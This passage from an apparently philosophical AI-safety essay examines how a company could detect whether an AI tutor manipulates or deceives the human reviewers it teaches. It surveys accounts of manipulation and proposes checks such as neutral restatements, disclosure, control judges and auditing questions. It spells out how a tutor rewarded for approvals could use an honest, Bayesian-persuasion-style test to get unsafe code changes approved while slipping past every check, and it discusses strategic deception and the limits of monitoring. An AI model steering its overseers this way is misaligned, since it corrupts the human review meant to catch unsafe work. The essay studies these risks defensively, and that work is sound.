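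If the idea of reason were widened to include appropriate emotions, the story would no longer count as bypassing reason. But the assessor would then have to decide which emotions were appropriate, which is close to the question the bypass criterion was supposed to answer.

Neil Levy challenges the same reading from the opposite direction in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or changing what they cost. Levy argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, contrary to the common objection that nudges bypass reasoning. For example, candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, probably because voters take the order as an implicit recommendation. That recommendation is worthless because the order is usually alphabetical or random, but following recommendations is generally sensible.

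Levy also discusses an experiment in which researchers described a patient to lung specialists and asked whether they would order a CT scan. 54 per cent said yes. When the researchers said that someone had already ordered the scan, 71 per cent let it go ahead rather than cancelling it. The researchers blamed an irrational bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same in both versions. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs.

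The same reasoning applies if the payments company's review software preselects "approve". Accepting the default makes sense if a colleague set it after studying the change. If the AI that wrote the change set it, the reviewer is relying on the same sensible habit, but the recommendation comes from an interested party. Levy accepts that people can misuse nudges to supply bad reasons, and says that such nudges bypass reasoning no more than lies do. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, warns that because people can reason well while someone nudges them, a designer can use that reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends.

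If Levy is right, an assessor learns little by finding that a reviewer used a mental shortcut. It matters more whether the shortcut was based on reliable information. Some recent definitions of manipulation move in this direction. Massimo Renzo, for instance, holds that manipulators use a person's capacity for reasoning to make the person respond badly to the reasons they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such accounts must specify which reasons they mean, since a response can be reasonable given someone's beliefs but unreasonable given the facts.

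### Taking the tutor's word

Every version of the criterion has trouble with cases where a person trusts the AI. Tarsney points out that an AI might bypass someone's deliberation by being so trustworthy that the person just believes it. Taken literally, the definition by Kenton and colleagues could count a true answer as manipulation. If the reviewer accepts the answer on trust and then approves a sound change, the reviewer has not deliberated and the approval benefits the tutor.

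The payments company cannot avoid this by telling the reviewer to check every answer against years of records, because the reviewer would then have to redo the work the tutor was meant to save.

Tarsney concludes that we should look at outcomes instead of process, and ask whether people would endorse their beliefs on informed reflection. A defender of the bypass criterion can answer that the reviewer may reason about the tutor even without reasoning about each claim. The reviewer could compare a sample of the tutor's past answers with the original failure reports and decide how far to trust the rest. Believing a source with a good record is a use of one's reason, much as deferring to another doctor is.

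But a speaker can build a good record in order to manipulate you. In another of Gorin's cases, a speaker plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To prepare you for it, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, making true claims that are easy to verify, and criticising people who lie. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you all along, although everything he told you was sound and you had good reason to trust him.

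The same problem can arise even if the tutor plans nothing. Its answers about file formats and naming conventions may be easy to check and almost always right, while its answers about whether its own changes are safe are hard to check and much less reliable. A reviewer who has verified a hundred of the easy answers will tend to trust the others too. So the company should check a sample of the tutor's answers to the questions that decide verdicts, even though these take the longest to verify.

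### Restating the lesson in neutral words

These accounts fail as definitions, but each describes something an assessor can look for. There is no established protocol for checking whether a lesson bypassed its pupil's reasoning, though a company could put one together from published ideas.

One check separates the lesson's content from the tutor's presentation. A second AI system rewrites the lesson as a plain list of its claims, evidence and examples, removing praise, urgency, repetition and emotional language. Some reviewers receive the original and others receive the rewritten version, because nobody can unlearn the first lesson before taking the second. If the original changes reviewers' beliefs much more than the rewritten version does, something other than the listed content caused the difference.

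The difference may not come from manipulation, because presentation is part of teaching. A good analogy can make an idea clear when a list of facts does not. To tell teaching from persuasion, the company can also test both groups on past changes with known outcomes. In the invented results below, 70 per cent of those past changes were safe.

| Reviewers | Changes approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
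| No lesson | 60 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Restated lesson | 75 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Original lesson | 90 per cent | 75 per cent |

Here the original wording raised approvals by a further 15 points without making the verdicts more accurate, so the company would have reason to suspect the wording. If the reviewers who read the restatement had scored only 65 per cent, the original wording would seem to have helped people understand.

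The check can catch flattery, pressure and slanted phrasing, as well as lessons that overwhelm people. In one of Barnhill's examples, a member of Congress gives a complicated speech full of unfamiliar acronyms, then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and announces that the bill will wreck the economy. A plain list of what the speech established would have little connection to that conclusion.

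A restatement keeps the tutor's choice of facts, however, so the lesson about one-module changes would pass. The second system may also miss a subtle slant, or share it if both systems come from the same developer. And some facts have no single neutral wording. A restatement of the doctor's statistic would have to give both the death rate and the survival rate, and even then their order could influence the judge.

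### Asking the judge for the argument

The company could also take away the reviewer's notes and ask them why this kind of change is safe. The reviewer would explain each step, say which steps they had verified and which they had accepted from the tutor, and name a finding that would change their mind. A reviewer who approves out of habit, exhaustion or a wish to please the tutor will probably struggle to answer. The company can then investigate the claims that the reviewer accepted on trust.

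Some lessons that should fail would still pass. Gorin's voters could explain why they chose Jones. A reviewer who had learned the one-module rule could explain that modules limit how far a fault spreads and that the automatic tests had found nothing. Both statements may be true, but the reviewer would have no way of noticing that the argument left out shared data.

People with good judgement can also fail the check. Levy cites experiments in which thinking about reasons made people's predictions of basketball results less accurate and made their ratings of jams agree less with those of experts. Expert handball players chose worse options when they had longer to think. Similarly, a reviewer may learn from the tutor to recognise a dangerous change without being able to say how. People also invent reasons after the fact. Levy expects that some voters would do this if asked why they had picked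 the first name on the ballot.

The company can test whether the reviewer's stated reasons are the real ones by altering a change and showing it to them again. Suppose the reviewer says they approved a change because no other module reads the data. The company then shows them a version in which another module does read the data but everything else looks the same. If the reviewer still approves, either they did not notice the difference or the reason they gave was not why they approved the original.

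### Labelling manipulative tactics

A company could also use software to flag known manipulation tactics during the lesson. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people asked an AI for advice, on managing money for example, without knowing that the researchers had told it to push them toward a harmful conclusion. For about half of them, the chat window labeled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words, and explained the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the labels moved an average of 15.3 points toward the AI's position, and people with them moved 3.3 points.

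This is a large effect, but the labels were unusually good because the AI had to choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface read them directly from that plan. An assessor examining someone else's tutor would have only the text. The researchers also tried labeling 100 replies from the text alone, but abandoned the approach. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers agreed with each other at between 0.35 and 0.49, and a language model agreed with them at between 0.01 and 0.11. If trained people agree only moderately about which tactic a reply contains, software cannot simply learn the right answer from them.

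The design also leaves unclear what protected people. The interface revealed the AI's hidden aim along with its tactics, so learning the aim may explain most of the protection. Every participant also talked to a manipulative AI, so we can't tell whether the labels helped people distinguish manipulation from honest teaching or only made them distrust whatever the AI told them. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything will reject good changes. To detect that problem, an experiment would need to show some participants warnings on honest lessons.

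Even perfect labels would cover only the tactics on the list. A more capable tutor might find methods nobody has named, or might change reviewers' minds mainly through its choice of examples, in which case no single sentence would contain a tactic to label. The company can still use automatic labels to find conversations for a person to read, but it should not treat an absence of labels as evidence that the lesson was fair.

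### Requiring that the tutor could disclose its method

Another rule, aimed at hidden influence, is that a tutor may use only methods it could reveal. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes a version of this rule, warning that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, focuses on content instead. The February 2025 version forbids the assistant to pursue its own agenda by steering users, and gives selective emphasis and the concealment of relevant facts as examples.

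Rules like these guide a model's behaviour, but an outsider cannot check them by asking the model whether it feels comfortable. The philosopher Alan Strudler's criterion is easier to test. He suggests that influence is manipulative if a chain of events has the desired effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". So the company could have the tutor write down, before each lesson, how it plans to change the reviewer's mind. Half of the reviewers would read this statement along with the lesson. If the lesson loses its effect on them, it probably depended on their not knowing the plan.

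For example, the statement might read, "I will show you three failures first, because reviewers who see them early look more carefully for shared data." A reviewer could know this and still learn from the failures. But if the statement read, "I will praise your experience, because people who feel respected reject fewer changes," it would probably spoil the effect of the praise.

The tutor has to describe its method truthfully, but a system that misleads in its lessons may also mislead about how it teaches. It may also be unable to describe its method accurately, since training can favour a way of teaching that raises approvals without the system representing it as a method. The company could check some of the tutor's statements against its lessons, for instance by counting how often it gives praise or comparing its chosen examples with a random sample.

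Disclosure doesn't weaken open pressure. Janice's father could announce exactly what he was doing without making her feel less guilty. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites earlier research which found that disclosure can also backfire by leading people to give biased advice too much weight or feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. A reviewer might take the tutor's frankness about its methods as a sign that its conclusions are honest too.

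### A judge who reasons perfectly

All of these checks test for a fault in how the reviewer takes in the lesson. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described a way to steer someone whose reasoning has no faults. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and chooses which investigation to carry out. He must report the result honestly, and the court knows exactly how the investigation works. The same numbers apply to the payments company.

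Suppose the reviewer knows that 30 of every 100 new changes are safe but cannot tell which ones. The reviewer approves a change if the chance that it is safe is at least 0.5, which is the right policy if a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong rejection. With no further information, every change has a 0.3 chance of being safe, so the reviewer rejects them all.

The tutor wants approvals. It picks a test, teaches the reviewer how to use it, and states its error rates truthfully. The test passes every safe change and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Of 100 changes, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass, while the other 40, all unsafe, fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a change is safe given that it passed is

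0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

This just reaches the reviewer's standard, so the reviewer approves all 60 changes that pass.

| What the reviewer knows, per 100 changes | Approved | Approved but unsafe | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that 30 are safe | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The result of the tutor's test | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Exactly which are safe | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The test led the reviewer to approve 30 safe changes and 30 unsafe ones, so the tutor has obtained twice as many approvals as it should have. The reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time, no more often than if they had rejected everything, because the 30 wrong approvals cancel out the 30 correct ones.

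The fraction 3/7 is the largest that works. If the test passed a share q of the unsafe changes, the chance that a passing change was safe would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q), which falls below 0.5 as soon as q exceeds 3/7. More generally, if the share of safe changes is p and the reviewer's standard is t, with t higher than p, the tutor can get at most p/t of the changes approved. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. (At exactly 0.5 the reviewer could just as well reject, so a cautious tutor would let slightly fewer unsafe changes through.)

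None of the checks would reveal a problem. Restating the lesson in neutral words would not change the test's result. The reviewer could reproduce the argument and be correct at every step. There is no flattery or pressure to label, and the tutor has already disclosed its error rates. Even if the tutor also disclosed that it chose the test to get more approvals, a reviewer who already knew the error rates would have no reason to change any verdict.

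The company now releases 30 unsafe changes where it used to release none. Some would still call the lesson legitimate, because the reviewer agreed to use the test, understood it, and makes no more mistakes than before. But the tutor used good reasons in the way Gorin described, choosing them for their effect on the verdict. It influenced the reviewer by deciding what the reviewer would find out, and it had decided this before the reviewer began to reason.

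Part of the damage comes from the reviewer's standard. Most payments companies would consider a wrong approval much worse than a wrong rejection. If it is nine times worse, the reviewer should require a 0.9 chance that a change is safe. The tutor can then get at most 0.3/0.9 of the changes approved, or about 33 in 100, and only about 3 of those are unsafe. The reviewer is now right about 97 per cent of the time. But the test is still worth nothing to the company, because 3.3 wrong approvals, each nine times worse than a wrong rejection, do as much harm as wrongly rejecting all 30 safe changes. A stricter standard reduces failures, but a tutor that knows the standard can still keep the whole benefit of the lesson for itself.

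### When the judge can ask for another test

One could reply that real reviewers don't have to settle for the tutor's test and can ask for another. Suppose the reviewer has an engineer from the previous firm check the 60 changes that passed for shared data. If this second check clears every safe change and catches half of the unsafe ones, 45 changes remain, of which 30 are safe. The reviewer's verdicts are then right 85 per cent of the time, up from 70.

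The reviewer also has some bargaining power. Since the tutor's test leaves the reviewer no better off than rejecting everything, the reviewer loses nothing by refusing to use it. The company could announce that it will approve only changes with at least a 0.9 chance of being safe, even though its costs would justify approving at 0.5. A tutor that wants approvals would then do better to offer the more accurate test and get 33 approvals than to get none. This works only if the company keeps to its rule. Once a test has given a change a 0.6 chance of being safe, approving it looks worthwhile given the company's costs, and a manager with a deadline may make an exception. If the tutor expects exceptions, it has less reason to offer the better test.

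The reply is weaker if the second test misses the same faults as the first. If the engineer also overlooks shared data, the same 30 unsafe changes may pass both tests, leaving the verdicts no more accurate than before. Two clean results could even make things worse if the reviewer assumes the tests are independent and becomes more confident. The company therefore needs tests that catch different faults. To choose them, it could run each test on past changes that went wrong and see whether the tests miss the same ones.

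The reply fails altogether when the reviewer does not know what to ask for. A reviewer who does not know that the modules share data will not request a test for it, and the company brought in the tutor because the reviewer lacked this kind of knowledge. General questions can help a little. Tarsney discusses a suggestion by Evans and colleagues that users ask an AI whether they would significantly change their minds after a day of independent research. If the reviewer asked this about a code change that had passed the tutor's test, an honest answer would be that the chances are about even. The reviewer could have worked that out from the error rates, but the answer might prompt them to do the research.

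Tarsney doubts that such questions are a sufficient safeguard. A capable AI might gain so much unwarranted trust that people stop asking, or might answer in a way that misleads without being plainly false. The example also assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rates, whereas a real reviewer may know them only from the tutor. The company can measure the rates itself if it has enough past changes with known outcomes and the new changes resemble them. If the AI now writes kinds of changes that the previous firm never made, the old failures are weak evidence of how many unsafe changes the test lets through.

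## Would the judge endorse the lesson on reflection?

A reviewer who learned that the tutor had chosen its test to win approvals would have no reason to change any verdict but might still object to the lesson. Under the endorsement criterion, that objection counts against the lesson if the reviewer would still hold it after informed reflection.

The criterion could mean at least four things. It could require that the judge approves of the lesson afterwards, or approves of it after learning how the tutor designed it. It could also require that the judge would not disown the new belief on learning where it came from, or that the judge would endorse the belief after seeing all the available evidence and thinking it over.

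### Approval after the lesson

The easiest check is to ask the reviewer afterwards whether the lesson was fair. This catches anything the reviewer noticed and disliked, such as nagging or a rushed pace. Janice, who cancelled her trip to Brazil out of guilt, might well say a week later that her father had treated her badly. But people can't object to influence they don't know about. The martini drinker whose friends secretly arranged the articles about calories thought her decision was good.

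So the company could first tell the reviewer how the tutor designed the lesson, for example that it picked 20 past changes out of 10,000 and that its developers rewarded it for approvals. The company would then ask whether the reviewer approves of the method. The earlier disclosure experiment measured whether a lesson still works on someone who knows the method. The two results can differ because someone in Janice's position can recognize the method, disapprove of it and still be swayed by it.

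Knowing how a lesson was designed helps a reviewer less when the problem is in its content. For example, a reviewer who learns that the tutor chose its examples because they were short and clear will probably approve, but still won't know that none of them involved shared data.

### Learning where a belief came from

The philosopher John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, also gives weight to history, but he focuses on people's attitude to what they have become rather than to the process that shaped them. He imagines a woman who discovers that she is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, she is not autonomous with respect to it. People who think their upbringing was too strict but accept how they turned out are still autonomous.

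The same distinction applies to lessons. A reviewer might learn that the tutor opened with three alarming failures to frighten them, and reject that design but still want to keep the belief that shared data is dangerous.

Christman requires only that people not be alienated from a trait, not that they approve of it wholeheartedly. This means that they neither want to reject the trait nor feel that it constrains them like an outside force. Quante (2012) argues in *Autonomous by default* that this condition is ambiguous. If it excludes only deep alienation, it is too weak, because most troubled cases pass. If it excludes every degree of alienation, it is about as demanding as the wholehearted approval it was meant to replace. A reviewer who says "I have doubts about that lesson, but I can live with it" passes on the first reading and fails on the second, so the company would have to choose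 a reading before it asks.

Christman wrote about values and character traits, so applying his account to a belief about software extends it. Few people feel alienated from a belief about shared data. The nearest equivalent to alienation is that the reviewer learns how the belief arose and no longer sees a reason to hold it.

He adds that people must be able to change a trait they reject. An unwilling addict may understand his situation very well and still lack autonomy. A reviewer who went through the rapid drill might also condemn it but keep approving one-module changes out of habit. So if a reviewer withdraws approval of a lesson, the company should test whether their verdicts change too.

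### Semi-ideal conditions

None of these versions gives the reviewer more information about the code. Tarsney supplies it with his benchmark of semi-ideal conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or a choice if

1. someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to it, and
2. she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

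"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. A statement can be any length, so the definitions apply to a sentence, a lesson or a whole course.

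Endorsement on reflection depends on what a well-informed version of the person would advise her actual self to do, not on what she would do with full information. A reviewer who had seen every record might approve a change immediately, because she would already know it was safe. But she might advise her actual self, who has not seen the records, to run another test first.

Tarsney wants stricter standards for AI than for people. We tolerate a car maker that advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible organisation, because we expect such omissions and can adjust for them, and because the advertiser is not much cleverer than we are. A tutor far more capable than its pupil could do more harm with the same mild methods, without stating a falsehood. Tarsney defines deception by its effect on the audience to avoid deciding what an AI believes or intends.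 He measures that effect against what the person would endorse, not against the truth, because he thinks a standard based on truth would invite paternalism.

Tarsney's conditions are only semi-ideal so that an assessor can put a real person in them, or close to them, and see what happens. He does not assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions. If he had appealed to a perfectly rational judge, the assessor would have to decide what such a judge would believe.

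### A lesson that goes too far

Suppose the reviewer gives a change a 0.5 chance of being safe, but would endorse 0.7 after studying all the records for as long as necessary. A lesson that raises the estimate moves it in the right direction, but can push it above 0.7.

The table measures the gap in two ways. One is simple distance. The other is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Tarsney mentions as a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For an endorsed probability q and an actual probability p, the divergence from the endorsed belief is

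q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| Reviewer's estimate | Distance from 0.7 | Divergence from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, before the lesson | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.65, after a modest lesson | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.88, after a strong lesson | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 0.95, after a very strong lesson | 0.25 | 0.32 |

A lesson that leaves the reviewer at 0.95 is deceptive by both simple distance and divergence, although the reviewer was right to become more confident. Divergence grows quickly near certainty because the reviewer gives the danger too small a chance, here 5 per cent instead of 30. A lesson that leaves the reviewer at 0.88 brings them slightly closer to 0.7 in simple distance but takes them further away in divergence. The company should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results.

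Whether the lesson is also manipulative depends on the reviewer's standard for approval. If the reviewer should approve only at 0.9 confidence or above, the informed reviewer would reject this change, and a lesson that produces 0.95 confidence leads to the wrong choice. If the standard is 0.6, the informed reviewer would approve the change. The lesson is then deceptive because it produces the wrong level of confidence, but not manipulative, because it replaces a mistaken rejection with an approval the reviewer would endorse.

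Averaging reviewers' beliefs can hide such errors. If a lesson moves one reviewer from 0.5 to 0.95 and another from 0.5 to 0.45, their average matches the endorsed belief of 0.7, yet each reviewer is further from it than before. The company should calculate each reviewer's distance from the endorsed belief, then average those distances.

The result also depends on which changes the company averages together, because a single average can hide the cases it worries about. In the earlier example, where 30 of 100 changes were safe, the reviewer began with an estimate of 0.3 for every change. If the full records showed exactly which were safe, the endorsed estimates would be 1 for those and 0 for the rest, and the reviewer's estimates would start an average of 0.42 away from them. After the tutor's test, the average distance falls to 0.30, so a company that looked only at this average would clear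 the lesson. But for the 30 unsafe changes that pass the test, the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when it should fall to 0, and the reviewer approves changes that they used to reject.

### Measuring what people would endorse

Tarsney describes a way to measure a system's tendency to mislead. An assessor would record people's beliefs and choices before and after they see the system's output, then compare both sets with what people endorse in the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. The assessor would repeat this with many people and many questions.

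He then concedes that this is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Testing a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce new variants of a model, each of which might behave differently.

The payments company has a smaller problem, with one tutor and one body of code. If three people spent two working days on each of 20 changes, the review would take 120 person-days, or about 960 hours. The company could perhaps do that once, but not every time the developer updated the tutor. Also, if the same reviewer supplies all three measurements, the informed judgement comes after the lesson, which may have affected how the reviewer reads the records.

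To reduce the work people must do, Tarsney proposes handing part of it to "defensive systems", AI systems that detect misleading output and add context to it. Developers could train such a system on a limited number of slow human investigations, rewarding it for comments that move people toward the beliefs they reach after long inquiry. In the software case, a defensive system might add a note to the tutor's lesson that several past failures involved shared data.

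Tarsney thinks defensive systems might work even against more capable ones, because it is generally easier to lead people toward beliefs they would endorse on reflection than away from them. A misleading speaker also has to keep its story consistent. As evidence, he notes that clever people have limited powers of persuasion, and that Einstein could not talk the world out of nuclear weapons. But differences in ability among people may be a poor guide to how persuasive a much more capable tutor would be. The advantage also goes to whichever side argues for the belief people would reach from the available records. If the tutor is right about something the records do not show, the defensive system has the advantage in arguing against it.

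### An objection to leaving out the tutor's aims

Some philosophers see Tarsney's refusal to consider an AI's aims as a weakness. Berger criticises both Tarsney's definition and Dung's in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, an extended abstract for a 2026 conference. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (2025), Dung holds that a system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Berger notes that Dung uses "goals" only as a convenient way to explain and predict behaviour.

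Berger argues that such behavioural definitions do not match what people ordinarily mean by strategic deception, that they include simple and less dangerous cases, and that they give researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. Berger proposes instead that a system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to believe a false claim, and has one internal state that functions as a belief that the claim is false and another that functions as a desire for them to accept it. The system must also represent its behaviour as a way to produce the false belief, and these states must cause the behaviour. Berger defines the states by their role in guiding behaviour, a definition so broad that even a thermostat has very limited versions of them.

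This would help a developer search a tutor's internal workings for signs of a plan, but it helps the payments company less because the definition, like any test of intent, would clear a tutor that itself accepted the one-module rule. The company has reason to prefer a definition that includes the simple cases. The harder question for Tarsney's definition is whether anyone can apply it to a judge whose knowledge comes from the tutor.

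### When the lesson supplies the standard

Suppose the reviewer has learned the one-module rule and looks back over last month's approvals to decide whether the lesson was good. Each change stayed inside one module and passed the automatic tests, so each looks safe, and the lesson looks excellent. The reviewer is being honest but is judging the lesson by the rule it taught. This is the self-certification problem, in which a judge's approval of a lesson may be one of the lesson's effects.

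Philosophers have long raised this objection to accounts of autonomy that depend on reflection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), Christman reports the worry that a manipulated person's judgements about herself may be just as tainted as her everyday decisions. If each judgement needed a further act of reflection to confirm it, the process would never end. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, most theorists would agree that reflection can stop at a non-arbitrary point, but they disagree about how.

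Christman answers that the reflection must be free of factors that guarantee a particular result. His examples include drugs, intimidation, and an education that severely limits people's chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. The last example could describe a reviewer who has learned everything about the code from one tutor. But somebody then has to find out whether the reviewer's reflection is distorted, and the reviewer is badly placed to do so.

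Christman also asks only for piecemeal reflection, in which people examine one aspect of themselves at a time, because nobody can step outside their whole character at once. This is reasonable for a person with a varied past. But if a tutor has taught the reviewer ten mistaken beliefs that support one another, the reviewer will examine each with the other nine in place, and all ten may survive.

Semi-ideal conditions reduce the problem, since the reviewer would see the original failure reports as well as the lesson, but they don't remove it. A reviewer who has learned to classify changes as "contained" or "uncontained" may read a report about shared data and attribute the failure to bad luck.

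### What only the tutor knows

Taken literally, Tarsney's definition would rule out almost any lesson about this company's software, because the failure reports are not available to humanity as a whole. An easy fix is to treat any information the company has as available.

Knowledge that only the tutor has is harder to deal with. Suppose the tutor has run a change through thousands of simulated payments and kept no record that a person could inspect. Based on the records people do have, the reviewer would endorse 0.4. The tutor is right that the change is safe, and its lesson moves the reviewer from 0.5 to 0.9. The reviewer's distance from the endorsed belief rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the lesson is deceptive by definition. A lesson that moved the reviewer to 0.42 would pass, although it made the reviewer more wrong. The definition can therefore penalise an accurate lesson when the available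 records are not enough, which is when judges need a tutor.

One reply is that the tutor should hand over its evidence. If it saved the simulation results, they would become available, and an informed reviewer could endorse 0.9 after studying them. The company should insist on this wherever it can. But some of what a system learns may be trained judgment, with no separate evidence to hand over. If the company counted the tutor's unrecorded knowledge as available, only the tutor could report what that knowledge was, so the benchmark would depend on the system being assessed.

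The condition about time is also a problem. When a tutor has learned a pattern from a billion public records, the information is already available in Tarsney's sense, because he requires only that someone present the person with the records. The result then depends entirely on whether the person has enough time to find the pattern, which might mean a week per change for the payments company and years for the biologist.

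If the capability gap is wider, it is unclear whether any amount of time would be enough. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) compares people evaluating the claims of a very advanced AI to a hunter-gatherer evaluating the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Before the hunter-gatherer could weigh the evidence, he would have to learn to read and then study geology and anatomy. We could say that he would endorse the claim afterwards, but we would be relying on our own knowledge that it is true. Nobody has that kind of knowledge to check the lessons of a tutor that knows more than every human.

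Tarsney doesn't assume that time to think guarantees a good conclusion. A stubborn reviewer might study the records for a month and still underrate the danger of shared data. A lesson that corrected this mistake would move the reviewer away from what they would endorse, so it would count as deceptive under Tarsney's definition. Tarsney accepts that people may endorse errors because the alternative is to let developers or regulators decide which beliefs are rational. A company that answers for failed payments may not be able to accept those errors.

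### Standards written before the lesson

There is no established protocol for preventing self-certification, but a company could combine several partial fixes. The reviewer could start by writing down, before the lesson, what would make it a good one. Someone else would later apply these standards, since the lesson might change how the reviewer interprets them.

This works badly for standards about the code, because good teaching often changes what pupils think a good answer looks like. An experienced programmer who has never seen this software might well write that a change is safe if it stays inside one module and passes the tests. The tutor's appealing rule would then meet that standard, and an accurate lesson would violate it.

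Standards about evidence are more useful, because they depend less on knowing the subject. The reviewer might write, "I will abandon a rule if it would have let through three of the past failures," or "I want to see examples that the tutor did not choose." The company should hide these statements from the tutor, which could otherwise satisfy their wording without serving their purpose. A more capable tutor might guess them anyway.

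### Judges who have not had the lesson

An untaught control judge is someone comparable to the reviewer who has not received the tutor's lesson. The company can compare the control judge's verdicts with the reviewer's, or ask the control judge to assess the lesson. But anyone who reads a lesson to assess it also receives it. The company could limit the lesson's influence by having the control judge first study a change and the original records, write down a verdict, and then read the transcript and look for faults. The transcript may also persuade the control judge less, because the tutor adapted its explanations to somebody else.

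The control judge's first verdict is a fair approximation of what Tarsney wants to measure, because the control judge has had the records and plenty of time, and has reflected without the tutor's influence. But the verdict is still not the reviewer's own. Quante points out that Christman's condition can be met by an onlooker who imagines the reflection on someone's behalf, and here the control judge similarly stands in for the reviewer. If the control judge is more cautious by temperament than the reviewer, the difference between their verdicts will look like an effect of the lesson. Using several control judges makes this less likely.

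In an invented trial, the taught reviewer approves 18 of 20 changes, and the control judges, after two days on each, approve only 13 of those 18. The lesson may have made the reviewer careless about the other five, or it may have taught the reviewer something the control judges could not learn from two days with the records. The company can ask the control judges to name a specific danger in each of the five changes and have an engineer check whether it is real. If the danger is real in four of them, the lesson has a problem. If the engineer finds no real danger, the result is inconclusive, because the engineer may lack the same knowledge that the control judges lack.

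Agreement is also weak evidence when the lesson appeals to a mistake that most programmers already make. The control judges may believe the one-module rule even if they never heard it from the tutor. And as the capability gap widens, the control judges remain independent of the tutor but lose the ability to tell whether it is right.

### Asking again later

The effects of pressure, flattery and tiredness wear off, so the company could ask the reviewer about the lesson again after a few weeks. In a later version of his definition, which Quante quotes, Christman has the person reflect "over a variety of conditions". To apply this, the company could interview the reviewer once on a quiet morning and again after a failed release.

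A reviewer's change of mind can have different causes. They may have forgotten why shared data matters, which can happen with good lessons as well as bad ones. If they remember the argument perfectly but no longer find it convincing, it may have depended on their mood at the time, or they may have learned something new.

The belief may also survive for bad reasons. A reviewer who spends three weeks approving one-module changes, and has seen no failures yet, will be even surer of the rule. Delay helps only if the reviewer gets information from other sources in the meantime, such as failure reports that the tutor did not select. If the tutor keeps teaching throughout, the second interview measures the effect of a longer lesson.

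Repeated questions can themselves do harm. Christman discusses the objection that reflection can undermine the commitments it examines. In his example, a woman announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her relationship. Her partner may be badly shaken even if she has decided to stay. Similarly, a reviewer who must keep justifying a sound belief may start to doubt it, and the company could mistake that doubt for evidence against the lesson.

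### Questions for the tutor

The reviewer could also ask the tutor directly. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that current systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. If a system meets this standard, people can detect subtler kinds of deception by asking it plain questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. The question about a day of independent research is one example. Another is whether a firm of independent auditors would judge that the AI had been misleading in the last few minutes of conversation.

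If the auditors have a public record of past judgements, it will often be clear what they would say, so the answer can be checked without much room for interpretation. By contrast, when a user asks "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?", the answer concerns the system's own workings. Evans and colleagues accept that there will often be too little evidence to check such an answer without reliable tools for looking inside the system.

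They also suggest asking several questions to catch honest mistakes, which assumes the errors are at least partly independent. If a tutor has a one in ten chance of being wrong on each of three independent questions, its chance of being wrong on all three is one in a thousand. But if the same mistaken rule produces all three answers, the chance that all three are wrong stays at one in ten.

Evans and colleagues say the method needs a system that is willing to answer many follow-up questions, rarely states negligent falsehoods, and never tells a deliberate falsehood to cover an earlier failure. People must also distrust any system that refuses to answer. Besides worrying that a capable AI could get around such questions, Tarsney objects that audiences for advertising and political messages often cannot ask anything and that unwary users may not think to. He acknowledges that Evans and colleagues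 do not claim the method is a complete safeguard. A reviewer talking with a tutor can at least ask questions, and the company can put them on a fixed list so that nobody forgets to ask or trusts the tutor too much to bother.

The company could have two engineers audit a random sample of lessons each month, checking them against the failure reports and recording which ones they found misleading. The tutor would predict the engineers' judgement of every lesson, and the company would compare those predictions with the findings on the sample. If the tutor predicted that the engineers would find none of 200 lessons misleading, and they objected to 4 of the 20 they examined, the company would know not to rely on its predictions.

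But the question is about what the auditors would conclude, and they can only object to faults they can find. If the engineers also overlook shared data, the tutor can truthfully answer that they would not call the lesson misleading. It can truthfully give the same answer if the question allows for a day of research and the danger takes a month to discover. The reviewer could ask about a month instead, but checking a single answer would then take somebody a month.

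## Would the judge believe it even if it were false?

If the reviewer and the engineers who audit the lessons all overlook shared data, they can all endorse the one-module rule after reflecting on it, and the payments will still fail. The sensitivity criterion does not depend on anyone's approval. A lesson meets it only if the judge would not have come to believe the lesson's claim had the claim been false.

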